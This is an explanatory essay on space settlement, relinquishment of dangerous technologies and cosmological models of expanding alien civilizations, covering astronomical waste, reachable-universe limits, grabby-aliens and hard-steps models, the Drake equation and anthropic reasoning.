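# How alien civilizations change the value at stake in one civilization's choices

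## What does a civilization give up by staying home?

Space settlement is the spread of a civilization, or of machines it has built, from its home planet to other stars and galaxies. Philosophers who think about the very long run consider it very important because nearly all the matter and energy within a civilization's reach lies away from home. Some of the technologies that settlement would require might also destroy the civilization that develops them. A civilization could therefore choose relinquishment, permanently giving up a technology because of the catastrophe it might cause. The usual view is that this choice would forfeit almost everything the civilization could have achieved. Other civilizations, if they exist, complicate that view because some might settle the same space.

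### Astronomical waste

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic account of this loss in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Stars are burning with nobody there to use their energy, and he estimated how many lives that energy could support. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. One star could power a planet-sized computer running at about 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated people at once, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each lives a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. For readers who doubt that a person could exist in a computer, Bostrom repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star and still found a loss of more than 10¹³ potential lives per second.

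Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to be a reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts for years or decades, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the value that a catastrophe would destroy. He estimated that lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would justify waiting more than ten million years. "Astronomical waste" strictly means the loss from such waiting, but according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase usually mean the loss from never expanding at all. Relinquishment causes this second, larger loss.

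In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom later included this kind of loss in his classification of existential risks, which he defined as risks that threaten the early extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. One of his four classes is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the technological capabilities it could have had. A civilization that permanently gave up the means of settling space would belong to this class, even if its life at home were long and pleasant.

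### How far a civilization could reach

The supercluster is only a small part of what a civilization starting from Earth might settle. The expansion of space sets the outer limit. Farther galaxies recede faster, and because the expansion is accelerating, a traveler who sets out for a sufficiently remote galaxy will never arrive, even at the speed of light.

The philosopher Toby Ord works out where the limit falls in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). He measures distance on a grid that stretches along with space, so that galaxies stay roughly fixed on it (cosmologists call this comoving distance). Let a(t) be the scale of space at time t relative to today. In a year, light crosses 1/a(t) light years of the grid, and less each year as a(t) grows. The total distance it can still cover is

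D = ∫ c dt / a(t), taken from now to the infinite future.

In the long run a(t) grows exponentially, so the integral is finite. Ord estimates that lengths will eventually double every 12 billion years. If that rate held from today, D would be 12/ln 2, or about 17 billion light years. His full calculation gives 16.5 billion light years, slightly less because space is expanding proportionally faster now than it will later.

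Ord calls the sphere of this radius the affectable universe. The observable universe is much bigger, with a radius of 46.4 billion light years, because light from its edge set out near the beginning of time, when everything was closer together. The affectable universe has 0.356 times the radius of the observable universe, and so 0.045 times the volume. This agrees with the figure of about 4.5% in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, a report on how civilizations might spread. Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. An older survey, *A Map of the Universe*, gives about 2 × 10²¹ stars within the same kind of boundary.

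The volume a civilization on Earth could reach shrinks by one part in five billion each year, or about three galaxies, so waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of it. After about 150 billion years, the civilization could reach nothing beyond the Local Group, the 55 galaxies, including the Milky Way, that gravity holds together. These figures depend on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, behaving as the standard cosmological model describes. Ord cautions that the limits would have to be recalculated if the acceleration does not last.

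Spacecraft travel slower than light, so the reachable universe, the region that probes leaving Earth now could ever reach, is smaller than Ord's sphere. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who like Ord worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated its size in *Eternity in six hours* (2013). In their scheme, machines dismantle Mercury and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The swarm powers launchers that fire probes directly at every galaxy in range. Each probe carries a rocket for braking and a 30-gram replicator, a device that builds copies of itself from the material it finds on arrival. A better rocket can stop a faster probe, and a faster probe gets farther:

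| Probe speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket | Greatest distance (billion light years) | Galaxies in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 4.0 | 116 million |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 7.6 | 762 million |
| 99% | Matter–antimatter | 13.3 | 4.1 billion |

The fusion version needs the most energy, but only six hours of the Sun's output. If the replicator weighed 500 tons, the same launches would take about 11,400 years of the Sun's output, still a short time by cosmic standards.

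At half the speed of light, Ord's method gives a range of about 8 billion light years, twice the distance in the table. The ranges differ because Armstrong and Sandberg let their probes coast, so the expansion of the universe gradually slows them, whereas Ord supposes that travelers stop along the way and accelerate again. Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts are lower partly because they include only bright galaxies. Speed matters more than either difference because volume grows with the cube of distance. At a tenth of light speed, a civilization could reach only a thousandth of the matter in Ord's sphere, though that is still about 20 million galaxies.

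Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for settling other galaxies relies on self-replicating machines and on artificial intelligence that can run them unattended. Bostrom lists machine intelligence and molecular nanotechnology among the technologies that may carry significant existential risk, so some of the tools for settling space are ones people have reason to fear. The clearest example is misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a crewed ship with a factory on board could in principle do a replicator's job, but it would weigh thousands of tons. A civilization that gave up advanced AI would at least lose the route to other galaxies that takes fewer resources, and it might lose every route.

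### The break-even probability in an empty universe

Suppose a civilization must choose permanently between going ahead with a technology of this kind and giving it up. Successful expansion has a value of 1, and catastrophe has a value of 0. Restraint has a value of s, the fraction of the value of successful expansion that the civilization can achieve at home.

If value grows in proportion to resources, s is tiny. Ord estimates that Earth intercepts about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, the Sun emits 4 × 10²⁶, and all the stars in the affectable universe together emit around 4 × 10⁴⁶. A civilization that used the whole output of its own star would have s = 10⁻²⁰, and one that used only the sunlight falling on its planet would have s of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰. Bostrom's population figures also give a tiny s, about 10⁻¹⁶. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would have 10¹⁸ years of life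 in total, while his lower bound for biological humans spread through the accessible universe is 10³⁴.

Now let p be the probability that going ahead ends in catastrophe. The expected value of going ahead is (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0, or simply 1 − p, and the value of restraint is s. The break-even probability p*, at which the two options are equally good, is therefore

p* = 1 − s.

If s is 10⁻²⁰, p* differs from 1 only in the twentieth decimal place. Anyone who followed the formula exactly would go ahead with a technology that had a 999,999 in a million chance of killing everyone. The deaths of about eight billion people would make almost no difference to the calculation.

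Bostrom instead advised that a civilization should wait and make the technology safer if it can, since it loses little by waiting. The formula applies only when the alternative is to give up the technology forever. It also has every weakness of expected-value reasoning about huge payoffs. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2022) discusses one of these, fanaticism, which is the readiness to base decisions on small probabilities of extreme outcomes.

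The result also depends on the assumption that doubling the resources doubles the value. Bostrom observed that his own conclusion requires only that some significant part of what matters keeps growing with the number of lives, and that later lives count as much as earlier ones. The break-even probability depends more heavily on the assumption. If a single planet could fully supply half of everything worth having, s would be at least one half and p* at most one half. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive would also get a larger s, unless those people could expect to live long enough to share in the settlement of space.

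### The premise that nobody else will use the space

The values 1, 0 and s count only what Earth's civilization produces. The worth of a choice depends on its counterfactual value, the difference between the value in the universe if a civilization acts and if it doesn't. The two measures agree when the universe is otherwise empty, but differ if someone else would have settled the same galaxies. Humanity's descendants might fill a billion galaxies with flourishing lives and leave the universe no better than it would have been, because another civilization would have done just as well there.

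Ord states that his limits describe what a civilization could achieve in an otherwise lifeless universe. Bostrom came close to stating the same premise in a footnote to his 2003 paper, where he explained why he had counted only the Virgo Supercluster. He wrote that the larger the region, the less certain anyone can be that others will not have colonized much of it before humans get there. That possibility lowers the value of expanding, but the footnote leaves out civilizations that would arrive later and find the space free only because humanity had stayed away. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom did consider a replacement from Earth, a new intelligent species that evolves after human extinction. He thought such a species was far from certain to appear and might lack the qualities that people have reason to value. Both doubts apply equally to replacements from other stars.

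Christian Tarsney, also a philosopher, built replacement into a formal model. He compares spending a million dollars on public health with spending it on lowering the risk that humanity dies out in the next thousand years. In slightly simplified notation, the far-future value of the second option is

V = Δ × ∫ [v₁ + v₂N(t)] e^(−rt) dt.

Here Δ is the increase in the probability of survival that the money buys, v₁ is the value a surviving civilization produces each year on Earth, and v₂ is the value it produces each year around every other star it has settled. N(t), the number of those stars, grows with the cube of time because settlers spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The last factor, e^(−rt), is the probability that by time t nothing has happened to make humanity's earlier survival irrelevant. Tarsney's r is the annual rate of such events, which include both later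 catastrophes and the arrival of another civilization that would fill the gap in humanity's absence.

Tarsney considers it safe to assume that r, the rate at which replacements arise from Earth and space combined, is no more than one in a million per year. He also notes that estimates of how often intelligent civilizations arise span more than 200 orders of magnitude. At one in a million per year, reducing extinction risk does about 47 million times as much good as the public health program. At one in a billion, it does about 4 × 10¹⁶ times as much, an increase of nearly a billionfold. The choice of r hardly matters for Tarsney's own comparison, since reducing extinction risk wins either way, but it matters a good deal for relinquishment, where the whole case for accepting the danger is the size of the potential gain.

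Tarsney treats replacement as all or nothing. He assumes that once another civilization has arrived, it makes no difference, at least in expectation, whether humanity survived. This amounts to assuming that the newcomers take all the space humanity would have had and do as much good with it. But they might take only half of it, or take all of it and fill it with something worthless. So one unknown is how much of the value Earth's civilization gives up would be replaced by others, which depends on how much space they would settle and what they would do there.

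The other unknown is how much a catastrophe that began on Earth would take from them. An engineered plague that killed every human would leave the galaxies open to whoever came next. A misaligned AI might settle those galaxies itself and keep everyone else out.

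## How would expanding civilizations divide up space?

How much space other civilizations would settle depends on how often expanding civilizations appear, when they start and how fast they travel. Nobody has observed one, but several researchers have built models with only a few unknowns. They estimate these mainly from when humanity appeared, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, and from the fact that we see no signs of alien activity in the sky.

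### Bubbles that grow until they meet

The physicist S. Jay Olson built the first of these models to allow for the expansion of the universe, in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015). He used the mathematics of phase transitions such as boiling, in which bubbles form at random places, grow and merge until no liquid remains. Each expanding civilization in his model is a bubble that starts at a random place, and its frontier moves outward at the same speed in every direction until it meets another civilization's frontier.

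The fraction of space that nobody has claimed by time t is

g(t) = exp[−∫ f(t′) V(t′, t) dt′], taken from the Big Bang to t.

Here t′ is the time at which a civilization starts to expand, and f(t′) is the rate at which civilizations start at that time, per unit of volume. V(t′, t) is the volume that a civilization starting at t′ would hold by t if nobody got in its way. That volume is a sphere whose radius is the distance the frontier has covered:

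V(t′, t) = (4π/3) × [∫ v dt″ / a(t″)]³, taken from t′ to t.

The frontier moves at speed v, and t″ stands for each moment between t′ and t. As in Ord's calculation, a is the scale of space relative to today, so volumes and distances are measured on a grid that stretches with space.

The integral in the first formula is the average number of civilizations that started early enough, and close enough, to have reached a given point by time t. If civilizations start independently, the probability that none has reached the point is e raised to the negative of that average. The average includes some civilizations that could never have existed because another civilization had already claimed their birthplace. Including them doesn't change the probability, because at equal speeds the civilization that claimed their birthplace would reach every point before they could.

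A simple example ignores the expansion of space, so a is always 1. The unit of volume is a cube one billion light years on a side. If one civilization starts every billion years in every 100 such cubes, then f = 0.01. If frontiers also move at half the speed of light, a civilization that is s billion years old has a radius of 0.5s and a volume of 0.524s³. After five billion years, the integral is 0.01 × 0.524 × 5⁴/4, or 0.82. The unclaimed fraction is e^(−0.82), or 0.44, so civilizations have claimed 56% of space. Because the integral grows with the fourth power of time, the claimed share rises abruptly, from 10% after three billion years to 96% after seven.

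Olson's default scenario has the same speed and nearly the same rate, but he lets space expand and ties f(t) to the number of Earth-like planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old. In this scenario, expanding civilizations have filled about 88% of the universe by today. He chose these numbers for convenience, not as a best guess, but they illustrate how much the order of arrival matters. A civilization that started today would end up with an average of 0.31 unit cubes, which is about 300 times the volume of the Virgo Supercluster but only one part in 65,000 of the volume that light leaving today could eventually cover. A very early civilization would get hundreds of times more than one that started today.

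How fast civilizations spread matters even more than how often they appear, because the volume a civilization fills grows with the cube of its speed. Civilizations spreading at 1% of the speed of light would have to appear 125,000 times as often as ones spreading at 50% to fill space equally quickly. Olson therefore expects fast expanders to hold most of the universe even if they are a small minority.

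### Hard steps

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) kept the growing spheres but replaced Olson's planet-based appearance rate with a simpler one. The civilizations in this model, which the economist Robin Hanson calls "grabby," expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they control, prevent civilizations like ours from arising there, and lose territory only to one another. The model has three parameters: the expansion speed, a constant that sets how often grabby civilizations appear, and a power, n, that sets how steeply their chance of appearing rises with time.

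The power comes from an idea that the physicist Brandon Carter put forward in 1983. He proposed that the evolution of observers like us had to pass one or more hard steps, stages that would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. Suppose a hard step takes A years on average, and a planet offers only T years, with T much smaller than A. The chance that the step happens in time is about T/A. If there are two such steps, the chance that both happen is about (T/A₁) × (T/A₂), and they fall in the right order half the time, which gives T²/(2A₁A₂). For n steps, the chance is

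P ≈ Tⁿ / (n! × A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ).

Harder steps make this chance smaller, but how it grows with T depends only on the number of steps. Two steps that each take 100 billion years on average have about a 0.12% chance of both happening within 5 billion years and nearly a 0.5% chance within 10 billion, so doubling the time multiplies the chance by about four. With six steps, doubling the time multiplies it by 64.

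Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953, with cells in place of Carter's planets. A cell usually needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous, and the expected wait for each mutation in any one cell is far longer than a human life. About 40% of people develop cancer anyway, because a body has some 30 trillion cells in which the full sequence might occur.

The model also gives a way to estimate n, the number of hard steps. On the rare planets where all the steps happen in time, they divide the available time into n + 1 intervals that are equal on average, even if some steps are much harder than others. The last interval is the habitable time that remains after the final step. Earth has a total window of about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain for complex life. If 1.1 billion years is a typical interval, evolution has passed 3.9 hard steps. Life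 appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and taking that as the typical interval gives 12.5. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate of the power and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible. The range is wide because the evidence is only two intervals, which differ by a factor of about three.

### Why humanity looks early

About 95% of stars will outlive the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand. If planets around those stars can support life, nearly all of the universe's habitable time lies in the future. Hard steps make the imbalance much larger. If a civilization requires six of them to evolve, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing one.

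Hanson and colleagues combined the power law with estimates of when stars form and how long their planets last to work out how early humanity appears among civilizations. If n = 6 and no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, humanity is still among roughly the first tenth. If some planets last more than a trillion years and small stars are as suitable as large ones, humanity is in the first 1%, whatever the other settings.

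Small, long-lived stars may be bad places for life, because their planets tend to keep one face toward the star, suffer violent flares and lose their atmospheres early. Hanson and colleagues reply that this removes the puzzle only if we rule out small stars almost entirely, which they consider unjustified unless life must follow a path close to Earth's. For instance, many planets seem to be ocean worlds, where most of these problems would matter little.

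"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes that a deadline explains why humanity appeared so early. If grabby civilizations will fill the universe within the next few billion years, new civilizations won't have trillions of years to arise on planets around small stars, even though those planets last that long. A civilization can see empty space around it only if it arises before others claim that space, so every such civilization arises early. Humanity's date would then be unremarkable among civilizations that see empty space around them.

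### Estimating the rate and the speed

To estimate how often grabby civilizations appear, Hanson and colleagues treat humanity's current date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations begin. This requires only that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby, and that its place and time are not unusual among the origins of civilizations that do. Under these assumptions, they can estimate the rate from that date to within about a factor of two.

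Olson used a similar method in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2017). In his model, civilizations at our stage arrive in proportion to f(t) × g(t), where f(t) is the appearance rate and g(t) is the space still free. If expanding civilizations are more common, free space runs out sooner and humanity's date looks later by comparison. Olson assumed that humanity arrived at the average time or up to two standard deviations late, and solved for the appearance rate. Both methods rely on a single example, humanity, and assume that it is fairly typical. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's replication, Tristan Cook disagrees with Hanson about what our existence at this date implies.

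The empty sky is evidence that expanding civilizations move fast. If a civilization started a billion light years away, its light would reach Earth after a billion years, again ignoring the expansion of space. A frontier moving at a tenth of light speed would arrive after ten billion years, so people on Earth could see the civilization coming for nine billion years. At 90% of light speed, the frontier would arrive only 110 million years after the light. Fast expanders are therefore rarely visible, because they already occupy most of the places from which they could be seen, and observers mostly can no longer arise there.

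In *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2016), Olson calculated how much of the sky these civilizations should cover on average:

| Expansion speed (share of light speed) | Sky covered if humanity arrived at the average time | Sky covered if humanity arrived two standard deviations late |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 98% |
| 30% | 2.3% | 53% |
| 50% | 0.72% | 21% |
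| 70% | 0.18% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 0.016% | 0.51% |

Even the smaller percentages would be conspicuous, since the full Moon covers only about 0.0005% of the sky. Hanson and colleagues find that expansion speeds below about a third of light speed fit badly with our seeing no alien civilizations in the sky, and conclude that grabby civilizations, if they exist, probably expand at more than half the speed of light.

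### What the grabby aliens model predicts

With these inputs, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, and that each will eventually hold between 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁷ galaxies. If Earth's civilization expands, it should meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, depending on n and the expansion speed. With n = 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of outcomes runs from about 490 million to 2.2 billion years. With n = 12 and expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light, the range is about 190 to 880 million years.

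These meeting times apply when two frontiers approach each other. If Earth's civilization stayed home, the other frontier would have to cover the whole distance and would take a little more than twice as long to arrive.

Even 3 × 10⁷ galaxies is only about 0.15% of the 20 billion that Ord places within reach of light. In Hanson's model, Earth's civilization would therefore meet its neighbors after settling a tiny fraction of the galaxies it could have settled in an empty universe.

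Grabby civilizations would still be rare, at about one per million galaxies. Many more civilizations might arise and never expand, but Hanson and colleagues show that these too are probably scarce nearby. We should expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in the Milky Way only if more than 10,000 fail to become grabby for each one that succeeds. A ratio that high would be a bad sign for our own civilization's chances of expanding.

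### Do hard steps exist?

Carter inferred hard steps from the fact that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life, although nothing obvious connects the pace of evolution with the lifetime of a star. If observers usually evolved much faster than that, he reasoned, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth, and it would be a strange coincidence if the typical time matched the Sun's lifetime. He concluded that observers usually need far longer to evolve than their star allows, so the few that do evolve tend to appear after much of the available time has passed.

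Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) reject the first part of this argument in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They propose that evolution moved as fast as Earth allowed. Complex cells, animals and humans could each evolve only once the planet's surface could support them, which took billions of years of geological change. On this account, humans appeared late because Earth became able to support them late, and no step needs to be improbable.

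Supporters of hard steps point to five transitions that seem to have happened only once: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. Mills and colleagues give two reasons why a likely event might still look unique. First, evidence that it happened more than once may have vanished. Biologists long thought, for example, that complex cells had only once captured photosynthetic bacteria and turned them into permanent parts of themselves. Then biologists recognized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out long ago, nobody would have guessed that they had existed. Second, the first occurrence may have prevented later ones. Photosynthetic organisms, for example, filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which ended the chemical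 conditions in which life began.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and they acknowledge evidence for it. The five transitions are spaced fairly evenly, about 0.84 billion years apart on average, as the model predicts. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) still describes both accounts.

The astronomer David Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, addresses the first of the five. Recent work dates the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, soon after Earth became habitable. From this he calculates odds of at least 13 to 1 that life starts quickly under Earth-like conditions, though such conditions may be rare. Hanson, in his step count, instead takes the early start as a sign that there were many hard steps, each of which had to happen quickly, and the date alone does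 not show which interpretation is right.

If there are few or no hard steps, the appearance rate no longer rises steeply, which removes much of the case for a deadline. Some of the puzzle would remain if small stars can support life for trillions of years, since most habitable time would still lie ahead. But Hanson's figures for crowding and meeting times would lose their main support.

### A model without hard steps

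In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) asks how much of this still holds with fewer assumptions. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler argued decades ago that if other civilizations had ever arisen in the Milky Way, their self-replicating probes would already be here. Kipping extends the argument to the whole universe. He drops the hard steps and assumes only that each galaxy has a constant chance per year of producing an "infection," his word for anything that spreads and leaves no room for new observers. His three parameters are that rate, the speed of spread and the earliest possible start. His formula is the same as Olson's, apart from a small correction for galaxies that infect themselves.

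He then calculates how common infections would have to be to have filled half the universe by today. If they spread at a tenth of light speed and could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one galaxy in a million would have to produce one. With a more cautious starting date of 7.3 billion years, the figure is one in 240,000. If they spread at near light speed and could start at the earlier date, it is one in a billion, or about one star in 10²⁰.

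These figures are thresholds, not estimates of how often expanding civilizations appear. They do show that extremely rare ones could dominate the universe even if Carter was wrong about evolution. Because the unclaimed fraction falls exponentially as the rate rises, a rate ten times higher takes the universe from half full to 99.9% full. Nobody knows the true rate to within even a factor of a million, so it would seem to be a coincidence if the universe were about half full today. In Hanson's model it would not be a coincidence, because civilizations that see empty space appear mostly while the universe is filling up. Whether we may reason from our own existence in this way is a separate dispute.

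Kipping warns against running his simple model far beyond the present, because it ignores the decline of star formation and the deaths of stars. Predicting who would eventually hold the space around Earth still requires something like Olson's or Hanson's model.

### Expansion that nobody can see

The speed estimate depends on the assumption that people would have noticed a claimed region. Olson is less confident of this than Hanson. He expects the nearest claimed region to be very far away, and *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, puts the typical distance in his model at about a billion light years. The largest search Olson discusses looked for waste heat in about 100,000 relatively near galaxies, and he thinks finding a distant region would take specialized surveys. Hanson and colleagues accept that the changes might be too subtle for astronomers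 to have noticed. If so, an empty-looking sky would not rule out slow expansion, and astronomers might find long circular arcs where claimed and unclaimed regions meet.

In *Silent cosmic rulers*, Vinding (2024) describes hypothetical "quiet expansionists" that spread as widely as grabby civilizations but leave no clearly visible mark. They let new life evolve in their territory and intervene only to stop it from becoming a rival. They might do this to hide from enemies, avoid internal conflict or study young civilizations. If they exist, Earth could already be in their territory.

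The obvious objection is that such restraint requires remarkable discipline, because a single faction that used the stars' energy would expose everyone. Vinding answers that a much larger quiet majority could keep defectors in check, and that quiet and grabby civilizations might each rule separate regions. He claims only that the idea deserves some probability, not that it is the most likely one. It would matter a great deal for relinquishment, because a civilization living under quiet rulers could not settle other galaxies even if it tried, and so would give up almost nothing by staying home. But quiet rulers who let new civilizations arise set no deadline for them, at least until the rulers change their policy, so the idea does less to explain why humanity is early.

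Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues for another kind of quiet expansion, by small probes that would barely change the systems they visited. He thinks that once a civilization has industry in space that artificial intelligence can run and repair, sending out these probes would take so few resources and be so useful that not every civilization would refuse. A 10-kilogram probe traveling at 1% of light speed needs about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, which a square kilometer of solar collectors near Earth's orbit could gather in hours. At that speed it could cross the Milky Way in about ten million years, a tiny fraction of the galaxy's age. The probes would carry archives, instruments and perhaps the means to restart life.

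Ivliev concludes that no old civilization with this ability ever arose close enough to reach us, because otherwise we would expect to find probes in or near the Solar System, and we have found none. His calculation of cost and time is persuasive, but his inference from missing probes is weaker, because a dormant 10-kilogram object in the Solar System would be very hard to find. In his scenario, unlike in the others, civilizations leave a small archive at each star without using the star or necessarily keeping anyone else out, so they would replace little of what Earth's civilization might have built there.

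### One speed, held forever

Olson's simplest model and Hanson's both give every civilization the same speed. The usual justification is that physics sets the same limits everywhere and that civilizations approach those limits quickly compared with the time they spend spreading. Hanson and colleagues add that competition favors whoever moves fastest. But the pace of expansion also depends on how soon a civilization can make use of each place it reaches. Olson compared two kinds of civilization, one that traveled slightly faster and one with a shorter delay at each place. The faster kind did better if it started early, but if it started late, in a crowded universe, the kind with the shorter delay won more space.

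Critics have also doubted that expansion would be steady. In 1998 the physicist Geoffrey Landis proposed that settlements have a limited range and that some never send out successors, which can leave large regions permanently empty. Kipping considers such gaps more plausible for living settlers, who look for pleasant worlds, than for machines that can copy themselves almost anywhere. He also warns, as others have, against explanations that require every civilization to make the same choice. This warning helps defend the claim that some civilization will expand, but it gives little support to the claim that all expanding civilizations will behave alike.

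The assumption that possession is permanent is harder to defend. Olson assumes that expanders reach the limits of technology before they leave home, so no later arrival can be advanced enough to take their space. But equal technology does not prevent civilizations from collapsing, losing interest or fighting wars that nobody wins. Hanson and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that once space is claimed, some grabby civilization always holds it. Only their figures for how many galaxies each civilization finally holds require frontiers to stay where they first meet. They acknowledge that parts of a civilization might stop expanding or die. If a region could become empty again, someone else could settle it later, and arriving first would no longer determine who uses it.

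Hanson and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that space grows as a fixed power of time, roughly as it did before dark energy became important. Under that assumption, a frontier moving at a steady speed eventually reaches every galaxy, so grabby civilizations always fill all of space. In our universe, accelerating expansion limits how far any frontier can get. This limit hardly matters if neighbors meet within two billion years. But if expanding civilizations are much rarer than Hanson thinks, many will reach their limits before they meet, leaving the galaxies between them permanently unclaimed.

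## What does our own existence tell us about how crowded the universe is?

Researchers rely mainly on one example, our own civilization, to estimate how often civilizations arise, and they could not have observed a universe without it. Anthropic reasoning takes this into account, but philosophers disagree about how to do it. Given the same astronomical evidence, one rule makes it nearly certain that other civilizations will expand into the space around us, while another makes it likely that we are alone in the observable universe.

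### An estimate that ignores our existence

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the huge number of places where civilizations could arise and the absence of any sign of them. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argued that the conflict disappears once the calculation reflects how little we know. The usual calculation is the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way by multiplying seven factors:

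N = R × f₁ × n × f₂ × f₃ × f₄ × L.

In order, they are the number of stars that form each year, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the fraction of those planets that develop life, the fraction of living planets that develop intelligence, the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, and the number of years they remain detectable.

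People who use the Drake equation usually enter a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the mistake with nine unknown factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a civilization. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low draws can make the product tiny.

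The greatest uncertainty is about how often life begins. Sandberg and colleagues centered their estimate on one origin of life per habitable planet, which is generous, but gave it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Their model has an average of 27 million detectable civilizations in the Milky Way, but it also gives a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

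In the paper's calculation, the lack of signals from a sample of 1,000 stars raises the 38% only to 39%. Assuming instead that no civilization has ever settled our part of the galaxy raises it to 85%.

This calculation does not use our own existence as evidence. A universe where life arose once fits the data at least as well as one where it arose on a million planets. But if life arises on planets by chance, a universe with a million inhabited planets had many more opportunities to produce someone in our position. The rules of anthropic reasoning differ on whether that should affect our beliefs.

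### Three rules and two universes

Suppose there are only two possible universes, and that we think them equally likely before considering our own existence. In the crowded universe, 1,000 civilizations reach our stage over the whole of history. Most appear in the distant future, on planets around long-lived stars, and only 100 see a young universe and an empty sky, as we do. In the sparse universe, only ten civilizations reach our stage, and five of them see what we see. Every civilization has the same number of members.

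Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we reason as if we were drawn at random from all possible observers. The crowded universe has 100 civilizations in our position and the sparse one has five, so the odds are 20 to 1 in favor of the crowded universe, a probability of about 95%.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we reason as if we were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in some reference class, the group we count ourselves among. If that class is everyone in a civilization at our stage, a random member has a 10% chance of seeing what we see in the crowded universe and a 50% chance in the sparse one. The odds are now 5 to 1 against the crowded universe, which gives it a probability of 17%.

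SSA can also favor crowding. Suppose some civilizations in the crowded universe expand and occupy the other 900 planets before anyone can evolve there. All 100 civilizations that still arise observe what we observe, so SSA now favors the crowded universe by 2 to 1. Hanson's argument, that expanding civilizations set a deadline for everyone else, works this way.

The answer also depends on the reference class, and there is no accepted way to choose one. If it includes only observers who see exactly what we see, the two universes remain equally likely. If it also includes the inhabitants of expanding civilizations, almost nobody in a full universe is in our position, so SSA makes the full universe much less likely.

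Stuart Armstrong proposed anthropic decision theory (ADT) in 2011. It keeps the probabilities in the example at 50% each but changes how we choose. Everyone in exactly our position will reason as we do and reach the same decision, so we should choose as if deciding for all of them.

Suppose every civilization in our position can take a bet that raises its welfare by one unit if the universe is crowded and lowers it by one unit if the universe is sparse. The two cases are equally likely, and there are 100 such civilizations in the crowded universe and 5 in the sparse one. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of welfare, expects a gain of 47.5 units (half of 100 minus half of 5) and accepts. An average utilitarian, who cares about welfare per person, declines. The bet would raise the average by 0.1 in the crowded universe (100 units over a population of 1,000) but lower it by 0.5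 in the sparse one (5 units over a population of 10). In this example the total utilitarian bets like a believer in SIA and the average utilitarian like a believer in SSA, although they agree on every probability.

### How the empty sky limits SIA

In *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, Olson (2020) applied SIA to his model of civilizations as growing bubbles. His prior reflected almost complete ignorance about the rate at which civilizations appear, giving every order of magnitude the same probability.

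Let x be the average number of expanding civilizations that could have reached a given point by today, so that the unclaimed fraction of space is e^(−x). The number of civilizations that arise today and find empty space around them is proportional to

x × e^(−x).

The first factor appears because a universe that produces more expanding civilizations also produces more civilizations at our stage, and the second because those civilizations need free space in which to evolve. While x is small, multiplying it by ten gives nearly ten times as many civilizations like ours, so SIA favors the more crowded universe by nearly the same factor. The number of these civilizations peaks at x = 1, when 37% of space is still free, and then falls quickly. At x = 10, less than 0.005% of space is free.

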